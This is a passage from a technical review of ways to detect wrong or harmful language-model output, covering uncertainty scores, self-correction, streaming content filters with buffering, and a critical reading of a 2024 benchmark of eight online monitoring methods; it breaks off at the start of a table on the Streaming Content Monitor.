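In a 2025 survey, Kang's team reran many uncertainty methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a set of biographies. Each cell below gives the AUC for Llama-3-8B, then for GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
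| Semantic entropy | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.72 |
| LARS, a trained scorer that reads token probabilities | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.64 |

Semantic entropy does about as well on trivia as it did in the original studies, but less well on the other tasks. On trivia, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly better than semantic entropy and needed only one extra request. LARS does best on short answers, where it can learn from labelled examples, but not on biographies.

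*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty estimates on four tasks. The paper is newer than the survey but uses older models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, because one of its datasets, RAGTruth, has human labels only for answers that a fixed set of models had already written. The table shows the average AUC across the three models, with answer length in tokens as a crude baseline.

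| What counts as an error | Semantic entropy | Asking whether the answer is true | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong short answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A long answer with too few supported claims | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Accepting a question about something that does not exist | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| A statement that the supplied document does not support (RAGTruth) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

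On RAGTruth, semantic entropy did worse than guessing, and counting the tokens in an answer did as well as the best of the 46 estimates. Longer answers contain more statements that might lack support. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth contained an unsupported statement. The length of these answers, about 190 tokens on average, probably also makes semantic entropy less accurate. Two summaries that long will rarely entail each other in full, so nearly every sample may end up in its own group.

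The best method also depended heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and measured how closely the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the same model on different datasets, agreement averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. An operator therefore can't safely choose a method for checking summaries based on its results on trivia questions. Neither comparison includes a model released after 2024, so we can't tell from them how well these scores work on current systems.

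### Self-correction

In self-correction, the model writes a draft and then receives it back with an instruction to find faults. It next receives the draft and the criticism together, with an instruction to write a better version. This cycle can repeat until the model finds nothing more to change or the cycle reaches a set limit.

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Aman Madaan and colleagues reported that this procedure raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The biggest gains came on open-ended tasks such as writing a reply in a conversation, where human or AI judges chose the version they preferred. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

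Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues disputed that the method improves reasoning, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. They also found that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, though anyone who already has those answers doesn't need the check. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with that help, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it.

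The two sets of results are consistent. Almost any sensible criticism can improve a reply, because it can usually be made friendlier or more detailed, but revising a correct solution to a mathematics problem can only make it worse. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems, then revises its answers, fixing three of the ten wrong ones and spoiling nine of the 90 right ones. Its score drops to 84, even though it fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 10% of its right ones.

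Self-correction therefore depends on how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which the "is this answer true?" rows in the tables measure. The older models in Agnimo's study were close to guessing. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.83 on mathematics, so it had a better basis for correcting itself. Results from Tan's team show that consistent errors are harder to catch this way too.

The dispute has since narrowed to where the feedback comes from. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found that self-correction works well when the model gets reliable outside information, such as the results of running a program's tests. They found no convincing evidence that prompting alone works, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

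Training can also change whether a second attempt improves the answer. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers. Before training, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, go back over their own steps before giving a final answer, so they now make some of the corrections before anyone asks again.

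Language models can therefore sometimes correct their own reasoning when they are trained to do so or given new information, and the general claim that they cannot is out of date. These later successes do not refute the original objection, which concerned models that had neither. An operator who only adds "check your work" to a prompt still needs to measure whether the final answers improve.

### What the extra requests cost, and when they can start

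| Method | Extra work | What must be finished first |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 more answers, then one judgement per sentence for each of them | Nothing, to start sampling; to score a sentence, that sentence and the new answers |
| Semantic entropy, short answers | About ten sampled answers, then comparisons of meaning | Nothing, to start sampling; to compute the score, the samples but not the user's answer |
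| Semantic entropy, long texts | Extracting claims, writing questions and answering each question three more times | The whole text |
| Self-correction | One criticism and one revision per round | The whole draft, then the criticism |

The GPT-3 passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiment averaged eight sentences and 185 tokens. Checking one passage against 20 new answers therefore meant generating about 3,700 extra tokens and, with the judging model, making 160 judgements. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and suggest the contradiction classifier as a less demanding compromise. Generating fewer answers also reduces the computation, and the correlation with human scores fell only from 78.3 to 76.5 when four were used instead of 20.

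Most of the computation for semantic entropy goes into generating the samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so comparing them takes at most 90 entailment checks, one in each direction for each pair. According to Kuhn and colleagues, their small classifier compares a pair faster than the main model generates a single token. Farquhar's team used GPT-3.5 for the comparisons instead, which takes more computation.

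Sampling needs only the prompt, so an operator can generate all the extra answers at the same time as the one meant for the user. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing. Self-correction has to run in sequence, so a user who is shown only the corrected version has to wait for the draft, the criticism and the revision.

Their designers used these methods to check finished answers, but SelfCheckGPT can score each sentence as soon as the model completes it, provided the extra samples already exist. Xie and colleagues later tested it on partial answers. Repeatedly resampling from the current prefix would be harder. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a model rewrites the next sentence of a biography, one version may discuss the person's family and another their profession. The samples then differ because their topics differ, even if every fact is right. Probes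 that estimate semantic entropy from hidden states in a single pass avoid this resampling.

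## The 2024 argument that checks come too late

Guard models such as Llama Guard and the self-correction loop both start work on a complete answer. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues argued that nearly all quality assurance for language models has this weakness. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing methods mostly judge finished answers.
2. A verdict on a finished answer comes late. Readers may already have seen harmful text, and the operator has paid for computation to complete an answer that nobody should use.
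3. Language models write in sequence, so each token depends on the ones before it.
4. Signs of failure often appear early in the sequence.
5. Checks should therefore also run during generation, while there is still time to stop or correct the answer.

Models write in sequence, which no one disputes, so there is always a prefix to check. But an error may not show up early. The invented Frankenstein answer, for example, has no error in its first half. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that signs of failure appear early, which Xie and colleagues tested in a pilot study.

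### The pilot study

The team took 50 unsafe outputs, counting untruthful answers and faulty code as unsafe along with toxic text. They cut the outputs off at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, then asked three people and a set of automatic tools to judge the shortened versions.

The people identified about 88% of the untruthful answers and over 71% of the toxic ones from the first quarter alone. The tools identified 64% and 78%, respectively. For code, the people could decide only 8% of cases after seeing a quarter of the program, and only 15% after seeing three quarters.

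One of the paper's examples, an answer about star signs, shows how a falsehood can be visible so early. Star signs don't determine personality, so if an answer sets out to explain what a person's sign reveals about them, a reader can tell from the opening words that it is mistaken, before seeing which traits it lists. Toxic text can be similar, since one slur may be enough to show that the text is toxic.

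Code is different because a program works or fails as a whole. The first quarter of a program may contain little more than the function's name and some setup, and the bug may be in a line the model has yet to write. Even an odd-looking line can be harmless if a later line deals with it. All the sampled programs were faulty, yet people who had seen 75% of the text still couldn't tell whether about 85% of them were. So the study supports early checks on truthfulness and toxicity, but for code it is closer to evidence against them, at least for checks that only read the text. Later methods for code get around this partly by choosing better moments to check.

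### A study without good answers

The biggest problem with the design is that every output in the sample was already known to be unsafe, so a judge who called everything unsafe without reading it would have scored 100%. The study measures how many unsafe outputs a judge can catch early, but it cannot measure false alarms.

An online check that catches 88% of untruthful answers at the 25% mark might also interrupt anywhere from 2% to 20% of good answers. The pilot study's result is compatible with either figure, and few operators would run a check that interrupted 20% of good answers.

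Checking prefixes may also produce more false alarms than checking finished answers. A truthful answer about star signs might begin, "Leos are supposed to be confident and generous," and then spend three sentences explaining that no evidence supports this. If the answer is cut off after the first sentence, it looks much like an untruthful one.

One example in the paper's appendix is itself a false alarm. It concerns a program that should check whether an array is monotonic, meaning that its values never switch between rising and falling. The unfinished program returns "True" for an array with two elements, and Xie and colleagues treat this as a mistake. But two numbers can't change direction, so "True" is correct for every such array. The function's name does differ in capitalisation from the name in the tests, which could make the program fail for another reason. If researchers who know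 that a program is faulty can flag a correct line, an automatic check on live code will probably do so too.

The percentages for people and tools also don't measure quite the same thing, because people could answer "unknown" while the tools had to choose between safe and unsafe. The tools scored 78% on toxic text and people scored 71%, but some of the tools' score may be luck. If a tool had guessed at random whenever the prefix gave no evidence, a score of 78% would mean that it recognised only 56% of the toxic answers, and a score of 64% would mean that it recognised 28% of the untruthful ones. The tools probably didn't guess in exactly this way, since a toxicity classifier tends to pass text in which it detects nothing wrong. Each of the tools' figures is also based on at most 50 outputs, so the 64% has a margin of error of at least 13 points in either direction.

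Finally, the models were small and their answers short. The team capped outputs from open models at 100 tokens, or 200 for code. A quarter of a 100-token answer is 25 tokens, about one sentence, so the result is about whether a problem can be detected from the first sentence. It is hard to say what this implies for a 3,000-token answer, where the first quarter is several paragraphs and a single false figure could be anywhere.

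Later research supplies some of the missing evidence, though only for harmful content. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled the harmful words in about 12,800 harmful answers and found them spread roughly evenly throughout rather than concentrated at the start, so a check can usually find some before the answer ends. Their detector, trained to judge unfinished answers, caught over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of the tokens. Unlike the pilot study, this test included harmless answers, so the detector could not succeed by flagging everything.

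### Whether anyone was already checking unfinished answers

In their abstract, Xie and colleagues wrongly call safety analysis during generation unexplored. Their narrower claim elsewhere, that there had been no "comprehensive and systematic study" of it, holds up fairly well.

Commercial software was already checking unfinished answers in 2023. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the filter on Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. When a customer asks for streaming, or receiving the answer piece by piece, the default filter collects the text in sections and releases each one only after it passes the classifiers. An optional asynchronous mode sends every token to the user immediately and runs the classifiers at the same time. Sample output from that mode has timestamps from August and November 2023.

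Customers had noticed the effects by then. In the October 2023 post *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work*, a developer shared a log of a streamed Azure answer. Two lines arrived, then nothing for four seconds, then 262 lines within a single second. A reply, apparently from Microsoft staff, confirmed that content filtering can affect streaming, especially in Asian languages. The request also used function calling, so the filter may not have been the only cause.

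Guardrails AI, which makes open-source checking software, added something similar that December. The software joins incoming pieces of text into fragments and validates each fragment before passing it to the user (Rajpal, 2023, *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0*). The same release added a toxicity check, based on an existing classifier, that can judge a whole text or single sentences.

Li and colleagues cite a second 2023 tool, LLM Guard, as running ordinary detectors on partial answers. The dates make this a weaker example. In September 2023, the project's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, still listed streaming as a future feature. On 23 April 2024, eleven days after Xie and colleagues submitted their paper, the developers added an example of the tool working with a streamed ChatGPT answer, according to Protect AI's *Changelog*.

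Researchers had also been working on the generation phase. Xie and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues and Mudgal and colleagues on steering decoding, the step in which software picks the next token. A steering method estimates where each candidate token is likely to lead and makes the unpromising ones less probable. It acts while the model is generating the answer, but it changes the answer rather than judging it. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) lists a 2023 paper by Varshney and colleagues about "validating low-confidence generation", and *HALT* (2026) lists one by Su and colleagues on "real-time hallucination detection" from March 2024, a month before the paper by Xie's team.

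None of the 2023 product documents provides evidence that the checks work on partial text. Microsoft explains how text passes through the filter, and Rajpal how fragments reach the user, but neither gives a missed detection rate or a false alarm rate for unfinished answers. Even before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI's *How to stream completions* (2022) warned developers that streaming makes moderation harder because "partial completions may be more difficult to evaluate". The company's current guide, *Streaming API responses*, repeats the warning almost word for word. An operator in early 2024 could therefore switch on an online check but had little published evidence for choosing one. Xie and colleagues later made a real contribution by comparing eight methods on the same unfinished answers.

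Detectors designed for unfinished answers also took longer to arrive than the tools that ran ordinary detectors. In June 2025, Li and colleagues still knew of none that were publicly available. A month later, *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treated it as routine to divide methods for detecting invented facts into "post hoc" and "online".

### Holding the answer back

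Xie and colleagues are right that a check on a finished answer can come too late, but only if the reader has been watching the answer appear. Software can instead buffer the whole answer, holding it in memory until it passes the check, so that nobody sees text the check would have caught. Li and colleagues describe this as a choice, with ordinary detectors, between leaking harmful text and adding delay.

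The delay is easy to estimate. Microsoft gives the relationship

$$T_{\text{whole}} = T_{\text{first}} + N \times t$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ is the wait for the first token, $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $t$ is the average time per token. In a test run printed in OpenAI's streaming guide, GPT-4o mini counts to 100, which takes 298 tokens. The first token arrived after 1.14 seconds and the last after 2.82 seconds, so each token took about 0.0056 seconds. The table uses these figures to show how long a user would wait before seeing any text, leaving out the time the check itself needs.

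| Length of answer | No buffering | Buffering 200 tokens at a time | Buffering the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.1 s | 1.7 s | 1.7 s |
| 298 tokens | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |
| 3,000 tokens | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 18 s |

These are rough numbers from one run of one fast model. The same request without streaming took only 1.88 seconds in total, so ordinary variation between requests can be as large as some of the differences in the table. A slower model would make every wait longer.

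Buffering the short answers that Xie and colleagues studied would have added about half a second at this speed. It is hard to argue that an operator needs an online check to avoid that delay. For a 3,000-token answer, the wait is 18 seconds, and many people would assume the application had stopped working.

Full buffering is also enough when nobody is waiting for the output. A company that translates its product manuals overnight can check every translation in the morning, and a program that sorts incoming emails can wait for the complete label before acting on it. Full buffering is often better for code, because the operator can run the tests on the finished program, and the pilot study suggests that they would learn very little from reading the first part. In all these cases, a post-generation check covers the whole output, including any correction or disclaimer in the last sentence.

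Buffering doesn't reduce the other waste in the argument, the computation spent on completing bad answers, but this waste is usually small. If 1% of answers are bad, all answers are equally long and a perfect check stops each bad one at the 25% mark, the operator avoids generating 0.75% of the tokens. But the operator also has to run the check throughout the other 99% of answers. An ordinary detector that rereads the whole prefix after each token of a 100-token answer processes 5,050 tokens, compared with 100 for a single check at the end. Every false alarm adds more computation if the model has to write the answer again. The saving would matter more if bad answers were common or unusually long. It can also matter to customers who pay by the token, since Microsoft charges for an answer even when its filter blocks it.

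The case for checking during generation is therefore stronger for long answers that someone reads as they appear. Even then, an operator can avoid both 18 seconds of silence and showing everything unchecked by holding back a short piece of text at a time. Azure's default mode and the Guardrails AI release both do this, which makes them online checks with a small buffer. With 200-token pieces, the user in the table waits about a second longer for the first text than with no buffer. After that the delay nearly disappears, because most people take more than half a minute to read 200 tokens and the model can write the next 200 in just over a second.

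Checking an answer in pieces leaves less text to evaluate in each check. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the options in NeMo Guardrails, the company's checking software, which buffers the whole answer unless the developer turns on streaming. NVIDIA recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as those for invented facts. Pieces of 128 tokens reach the user sooner, but the check is more likely to miss a violation split between two pieces. To reduce this risk, the software also includes some of the preceding text in each check, 50 tokens by default.

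Some applications drop the buffer to avoid delay. NeMo Guardrails has a setting that sends tokens straight to the user while it collects them for checking, and NVIDIA acknowledges that users may see objectionable text before the check flags it. Azure's asynchronous filter has the same drawback. Microsoft promises a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the violation, or about 170 English words, and advises developers to be ready to remove text that users have already seen.

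An operator also needs to decide what happens when the check itself fails. If Azure's filter is down or doesn't finish in time, Azure sends the answer unfiltered with an error message attached. A developer who relies on buffering for protection has to look for that message before displaying the text.

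## The 2024 benchmark of eight online methods

The pilot study contained only unsafe outputs, so it could not show how often an early check would interrupt a good answer. Xie and colleagues addressed this with a benchmark that contains both good and bad answers. They ran eight methods on eight language models and seven datasets, and scored the results on five measures. The models include Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, and GPT models from OpenAI. The datasets cover factual questions, toxic text, translation and code. They include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions; NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google; and HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python programming problems.

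| Method | What it uses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | Chance alone | None |
| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement with newly sampled answers | Black-box |
| Box method | Whether neuron values leave their normal range | White-box |
| Quantitative method | Distance of neuron values from typical ones | White-box |
| Average entropy | Typical spread of the token probabilities | Grey-box |
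| Maximum entropy | Widest spread at any one token | Grey-box |
| Average likelihood | Typical improbability of the chosen tokens | Grey-box |
| Maximum likelihood | Improbability of the least likely chosen token | Grey-box |

Random alarms are the baseline. A method that can't beat them has found nothing useful in the answer.

### Two methods that watch the neurons

The box and quantitative methods come from research on image classifiers, which can fail badly on objects that were not in their training data. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposed running the training images through the network and recording the values of the neurons in a layer near the output. For each class of image, the lowest and highest values of each neuron form a box around the normal values.

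Their small worked example has a layer with two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's values run from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. When the network puts a new image in this class, the monitor checks the image's values against these ranges. It accepts the classification if the values are 0.03 and 0.35, but raises a warning if they are 0.05 and 0.36, because the first is too high. When the training values for a class form separate groups, the software gives each group its own box.

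A box gives only a yes or a no. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced this with a distance:

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the new value of neuron $i$, $c_i$ is the centre of the group and $r_i$ is the radius of the box in that direction. If there are several groups, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. Taking the middle of the example box as the centre gives $c = (0.02, 0.33)$ and $r = (0.02, 0.06)$. The values 0.05 and 0.36 are 1.5 radii away on the first neuron and 0.5 on the second, so the distance is 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the monitor warns about this image, as the box method does, but with a threshold of 2 it accepts the image. The quantitative method is therefore close to a box whose size the operator can adjust. Lukina and colleagues also had a person label the images that set off warnings and used the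 labels to adjust the monitor as it ran, but a chatbot operator has nobody to do this while an answer is still appearing.

Both methods detect unfamiliar neuron activity rather than mistakes themselves. In an image classifier, the two occur together when an image shows a kind of object the classifier was not trained to recognize, because it can only assign a wrong label. A language model can write a false sentence while its neuron activity looks familiar, and the activity may look unfamiliar when the model writes a true sentence about a subject that was rare in its training data.

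The size of the hidden state is another problem. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 4,096 numbers at each token. Suppose each number falls outside its normal range at only one in a thousand harmless tokens, independently of the others. There is then about a 98% chance that at least one number is out of range at a given token, so a plain box would raise an alarm almost immediately. Real neurons aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a rule that works for a small layer can become useless for a large one. Henzinger and colleagues treat false warnings as a sign that the box was built from too little data.

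### Entropy and likelihood for a prefix of four tokens

The four token scores use probabilities that the model computes anyway. Suppose a model is asked about *Frankenstein* and writes "It appeared in 1820", where each word is one token. For the first word, the model gave "It" a probability of 0.9 and "She" 0.1. For the second, it gave "appeared" 0.5, and "came" and "was" 0.25 each. It gave "in" a probability of 1. For the year, it gave 1818 a probability of 0.55, 1820 a probability of 0.25, and two other years 0.10 each.

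| Token | Its probability $p$ | Entropy of the step, in bits | $-\log_2 p$, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| appeared | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| in | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1820 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.90** | **0.79** |
| **Maximum** | | **1.64** | **2.00** |

Average entropy is $(0.47 + 1.50 + 0 + 1.64)/4 = 0.90$, and maximum entropy is the largest of the four values, 1.64. Xie and colleagues use "likelihood" to mean the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which gets larger as the token gets less likely. Their "maximum likelihood" therefore belongs to the least likely token in the prefix, here 1820.

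Entropy depends on every option at a step, including those the software did not pick. If the software had picked the correct year, 1818, both entropy scores would have been the same, but the average likelihood score would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.50 and the maximum from 2.00 to 1.00. The new maximum comes from "appeared", a harmless choice of wording. You can't tell from a token score whether a model is unsure of a fact or merely has several good ways to phrase it.

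In a long answer, the average can hide a single high-entropy token. If the model writes another 96 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 bits each, the high-entropy token in the year raises the average for the whole answer only from 0.31 to 0.32. The maximum still reflects that token, but it can never fall as the answer grows, so with a fixed threshold a longer answer is more likely to trigger an alarm whether or not anything is wrong.

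### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Two of the benchmark's measures are AUC and the time a check takes. The other three come from work on self-driving cars and drones by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. An evaluator first gives every outcome two scores, one for safety ($S$) and one for how well the system does its job ($M$). The three measures then compare averages over $n$ test cases:

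$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{with monitor}} - S_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{perfect model}} - S_i^{\text{with monitor}}\right)$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(M_i^{\text{without}} - M_i^{\text{with monitor}}\right)$$

Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes and residual hazard is the danger that remains, so together they equal the danger of the unmonitored system. Availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor's interventions.

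In Guerin and colleagues' example for classifiers, the safety score is 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, and the job score is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The check in the first section's example caught 80 of 100 bad answers and flagged 90 of 900 good ones, so it has a safety gain of 0.08, a residual hazard of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.09. Recall is the safety gain divided by the share of bad answers, and the false alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of good answers.

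On this scale, availability cost can't exceed 1. In the benchmark, the box method reaches 1.39 and 1.53 on NQ-Open. The appendix to the paper by Xie and colleagues explains why. They charge 2 points for flagging a good answer and give back 0.2 points for any other outcome. If $s$ is the share of all answers that are good but flagged, the cost is

$$2s - 0.2(1 - s) = 2.2s - 0.2$$

The cost can range from −0.2 to 2. A cost of 1.39 means that good answers that the box method flagged made up 72% of all answers, and 1.53 means they made up 79%. Both times it flagged about 96 or 97% of the good answers, which is close to flagging every answer.

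The formula can mislead readers in two ways. First, a check that interrupts good answers can still have an availability cost near zero. The check in the example above interrupts one good answer in ten and scores almost exactly zero, while a check that never raises an alarm scores −0.2. Second, the score depends on the share of bad answers in the dataset. An alarm that is always on flags every good answer, but it scores 1.56 if 20% of the answers are bad and only 0.90 if half of them are. Availability costs are therefore safe to compare across datasets only when the share of bad answers is similar.

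Guerin and colleagues warn that the choice of scores can drastically change how good a monitor looks. In one experiment, they simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that stopped the car when the images looked wrong. When they scored each image separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they scored accidents and lost driving time instead, the safety gain was 0.075 and the availability cost was 0.800. The monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost most of its driving time because it stayed stopped after an alarm.

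A single false alarm can cut off a good answer, and the user then loses everything the model would have written afterwards. The benchmark's penalty is 2 points whether the alarm stops the answer after one sentence or just before the end.

### What the eight methods achieved

The box method generally catches the most bad answers and interrupts the most good ones. Safety gain alone makes it look like the best method, but an alarm that is always on would have the highest possible safety gain and no residual hazard. The box method discriminates poorly between good and bad answers, with AUCs of 0.40 and 0.30 in two runs on TruthfulQA, both worse than guessing. If Xie and colleagues computed these figures from yes-or-no verdicts, an AUC of 0.30 means that the false alarm rate was 40 percentage points higher than the recall.

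An AUC that low suggests that the method tends to rank answers in the wrong order. TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions that appear often in training data, so repeating one may produce ordinary neuron values, while a careful answer that contradicts it could well produce more unusual ones. If that is the reason, the method is detecting unfamiliar answers, as designed, but on a dataset where those answers are more often correct.

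Average entropy does much better on TruthfulQA, with a mean AUC of 0.76. It also takes only about 0.00002 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT takes more than a second. At its speed in OpenAI's streaming example, GPT-4o mini could generate about 180 more tokens before SelfCheckGPT finished. An operator could calculate average entropy after every token without a noticeable delay.

An AUC of 0.76 is still far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a check with this AUC would have to flag about 44% of the good answers to catch 80% of the bad ones. With a threshold that flagged only 5% of the good answers, it would catch about 26% of the bad ones. Average entropy could help to decide which answers deserve a slower and better check, but an operator who cut off answers based on it alone would either annoy many users or miss most of the errors.

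Maximum entropy leads on code. This makes some sense, because one doubtful choice can break a program, and an average would hide that choice among the many brackets, keywords and repeated names that the model can predict almost with certainty. But on MBPP, where maximum entropy has a safety gain of 0.64, most of its lead comes from flagging nearly every program. It flags about 95% of the correct ones, and its AUC is 0.53.

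A score that takes the maximum over all tokens can easily flag most correct programs. If one token in fifty exceeds the threshold in correct programs, and these tokens occur independently, about 95% of correct programs with 150 tokens will be flagged. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but with an AUC of 0.53 this would gain little.

No method is best on every model and dataset, and Agnimo and colleagues later found the same for uncertainty estimates. Access to the model also limits the choice. The box and quantitative methods need neuron values, so Xie and colleagues could run only the black-box and grey-box methods on the GPT models. Customers who can no longer get token probabilities either can use only two of the benchmark's methods, random alarms and SelfCheckGPT, which is slow.

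Xie and colleagues report neither the detection delay nor the length of the prefix at which each method produced its result, which is the biggest omission for a benchmark of online methods. A method that flags an error after the first sentence can get the same score as one that flags it just before the last word, but only the first would keep the reader from seeing the error.

### Combining the methods

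If different methods catch different errors, using several together might work better than using any one. Much depends on the rule for combining them. Imagine five checks that each catch half of the bad answers and flag 10% of the good ones, and whose mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any check does | 97% | 41% |
| Flag if at least three do | 50% | 0.9% |
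| Flag only if all five do | 3% | Almost none |
| Follow one check picked at random | 50% | 10% |

A majority vote is better than a random pick here, since it catches as many bad answers with under a tenth of the false alarms. In practice, though, the methods' mistakes are not independent. Average entropy and average likelihood, for example, use the same token probabilities, so they will often be wrong together, and a vote that counts both gives extra weight to one source of evidence.

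Combining monitors has drawbacks in other fields too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the three measures to a vision system for landing aircraft, whose image detector makes errors on roughly 20% of images. Adding monitors one after another increased both the safety gain and the availability cost. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

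Xie and colleagues tried three rules for combining five of the eight methods, leaving out maximum entropy, maximum likelihood and random alarms. On TruthfulQA, the best-scoring rule picks one of the five verdicts at random and has a reported safety gain of 0.26.

Picking one check at random can beat a majority vote when most of the checks are poor. If one check catches 90% of bad answers and four others each catch 5%, all independently, a majority vote catches about 1% and a random pick catches 22%. So the result could mean that the five methods rarely agreed on which answers were bad. That would not be a reason to combine them, because an operator would do better to use only the good check.

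The figure of 0.26 is hard to believe. Over many answers, the safety gain of a random pick must be close to the average gain of its five parts, which is 0.138 in the figures Xie and colleagues list. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, because even in a test with only 100 answers the typical random variation would be about 0.03, and the reported gain is 0.12 too high. Either the rule did something other than pick at random, the gains come from different runs, or one of the figures is wrong.

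### Mismatches in the published results

Other figures in the same comparison also suggest an error. The comparison gives random alarms an AUC of 0.72 on TruthfulQA, but the main results give 0.52. Only the lower figure is credible, because random alarms should score about 0.5 on any dataset. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, their AUC would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests.

The results for code appear to contain a copying mistake. The quantitative method's row for MBPP repeats its HumanEval row from the main results, so the method cannot be meaningfully compared with the combinations on MBPP.

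Xie and colleagues compared the combinations only with the five methods that make them up. On Vicuna's answers to TruthfulQA, this left out maximum likelihood, which alone has a safety gain of 0.27, slightly above the winning combination's 0.26. On MBPP, it left out maximum entropy, which has a gain of 0.64. Without these results, a reader could conclude that combining methods beats using one.

Combining checks may be a sound idea, but this experiment gives no good evidence for it. An operator who wants to combine them should rerun the comparison with every individual method included, and compare false alarms at the same recall. The main results on individual methods are more useful, because the broad pattern doesn't depend on any one cell in the table. In a paper with mistakes of this kind, a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

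### What results from older models can still show

The benchmark's models date from around 2023, and newer models make different mistakes. Guerin and colleagues caution that a monitor's performance on one model may not carry over to another, even with the same method. The AUC of 0.76 for average entropy comes from older models answering TruthfulQA questions, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models.

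It could easily be lower, since token probabilities detect consistent errors poorly, and such errors made up a larger share of larger models' mistakes in the tests by Tan and colleagues. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. An average over all of that text would mix uncertainty resolved during the reasoning with uncertainty that remains in the answer.

The limits that follow from how the methods work still apply. An average hides a single bad token in a long answer, a maximum can only rise as the answer gets longer, and entropy is the same whether the model picks the right year or the wrong one. Two of the benchmark's leading methods also flagged almost everything, which shows why a high catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

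A score such as maximum entropy flags more or fewer answers depending on where the operator sets the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues, whose monitor uses a signal from a separate model, set their threshold with a statistical method called risk control.

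## A detector trained on unfinished answers

Li and colleagues trained a detector, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), on labelled examples of unfinished answers, which none of the eight methods in the 2024 benchmark had learned from. SCM gives each token a harmfulness score as the model writes it, and stops the answer once enough tokens score too high. They built versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

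### Why ordinary detectors fail on prefixes

For comparison, the team trained ordinary detectors from the same Qwen2.5 models to give one verdict on each complete answer. It tested them on complete answers and on growing prefixes. In the prefix test, an answer counted as harmful after a set number of flags. Each cell gives the result for complete answers, then for prefixes.

| Ordinary detector | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate | Macro F1 |
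|---|---|---|---|
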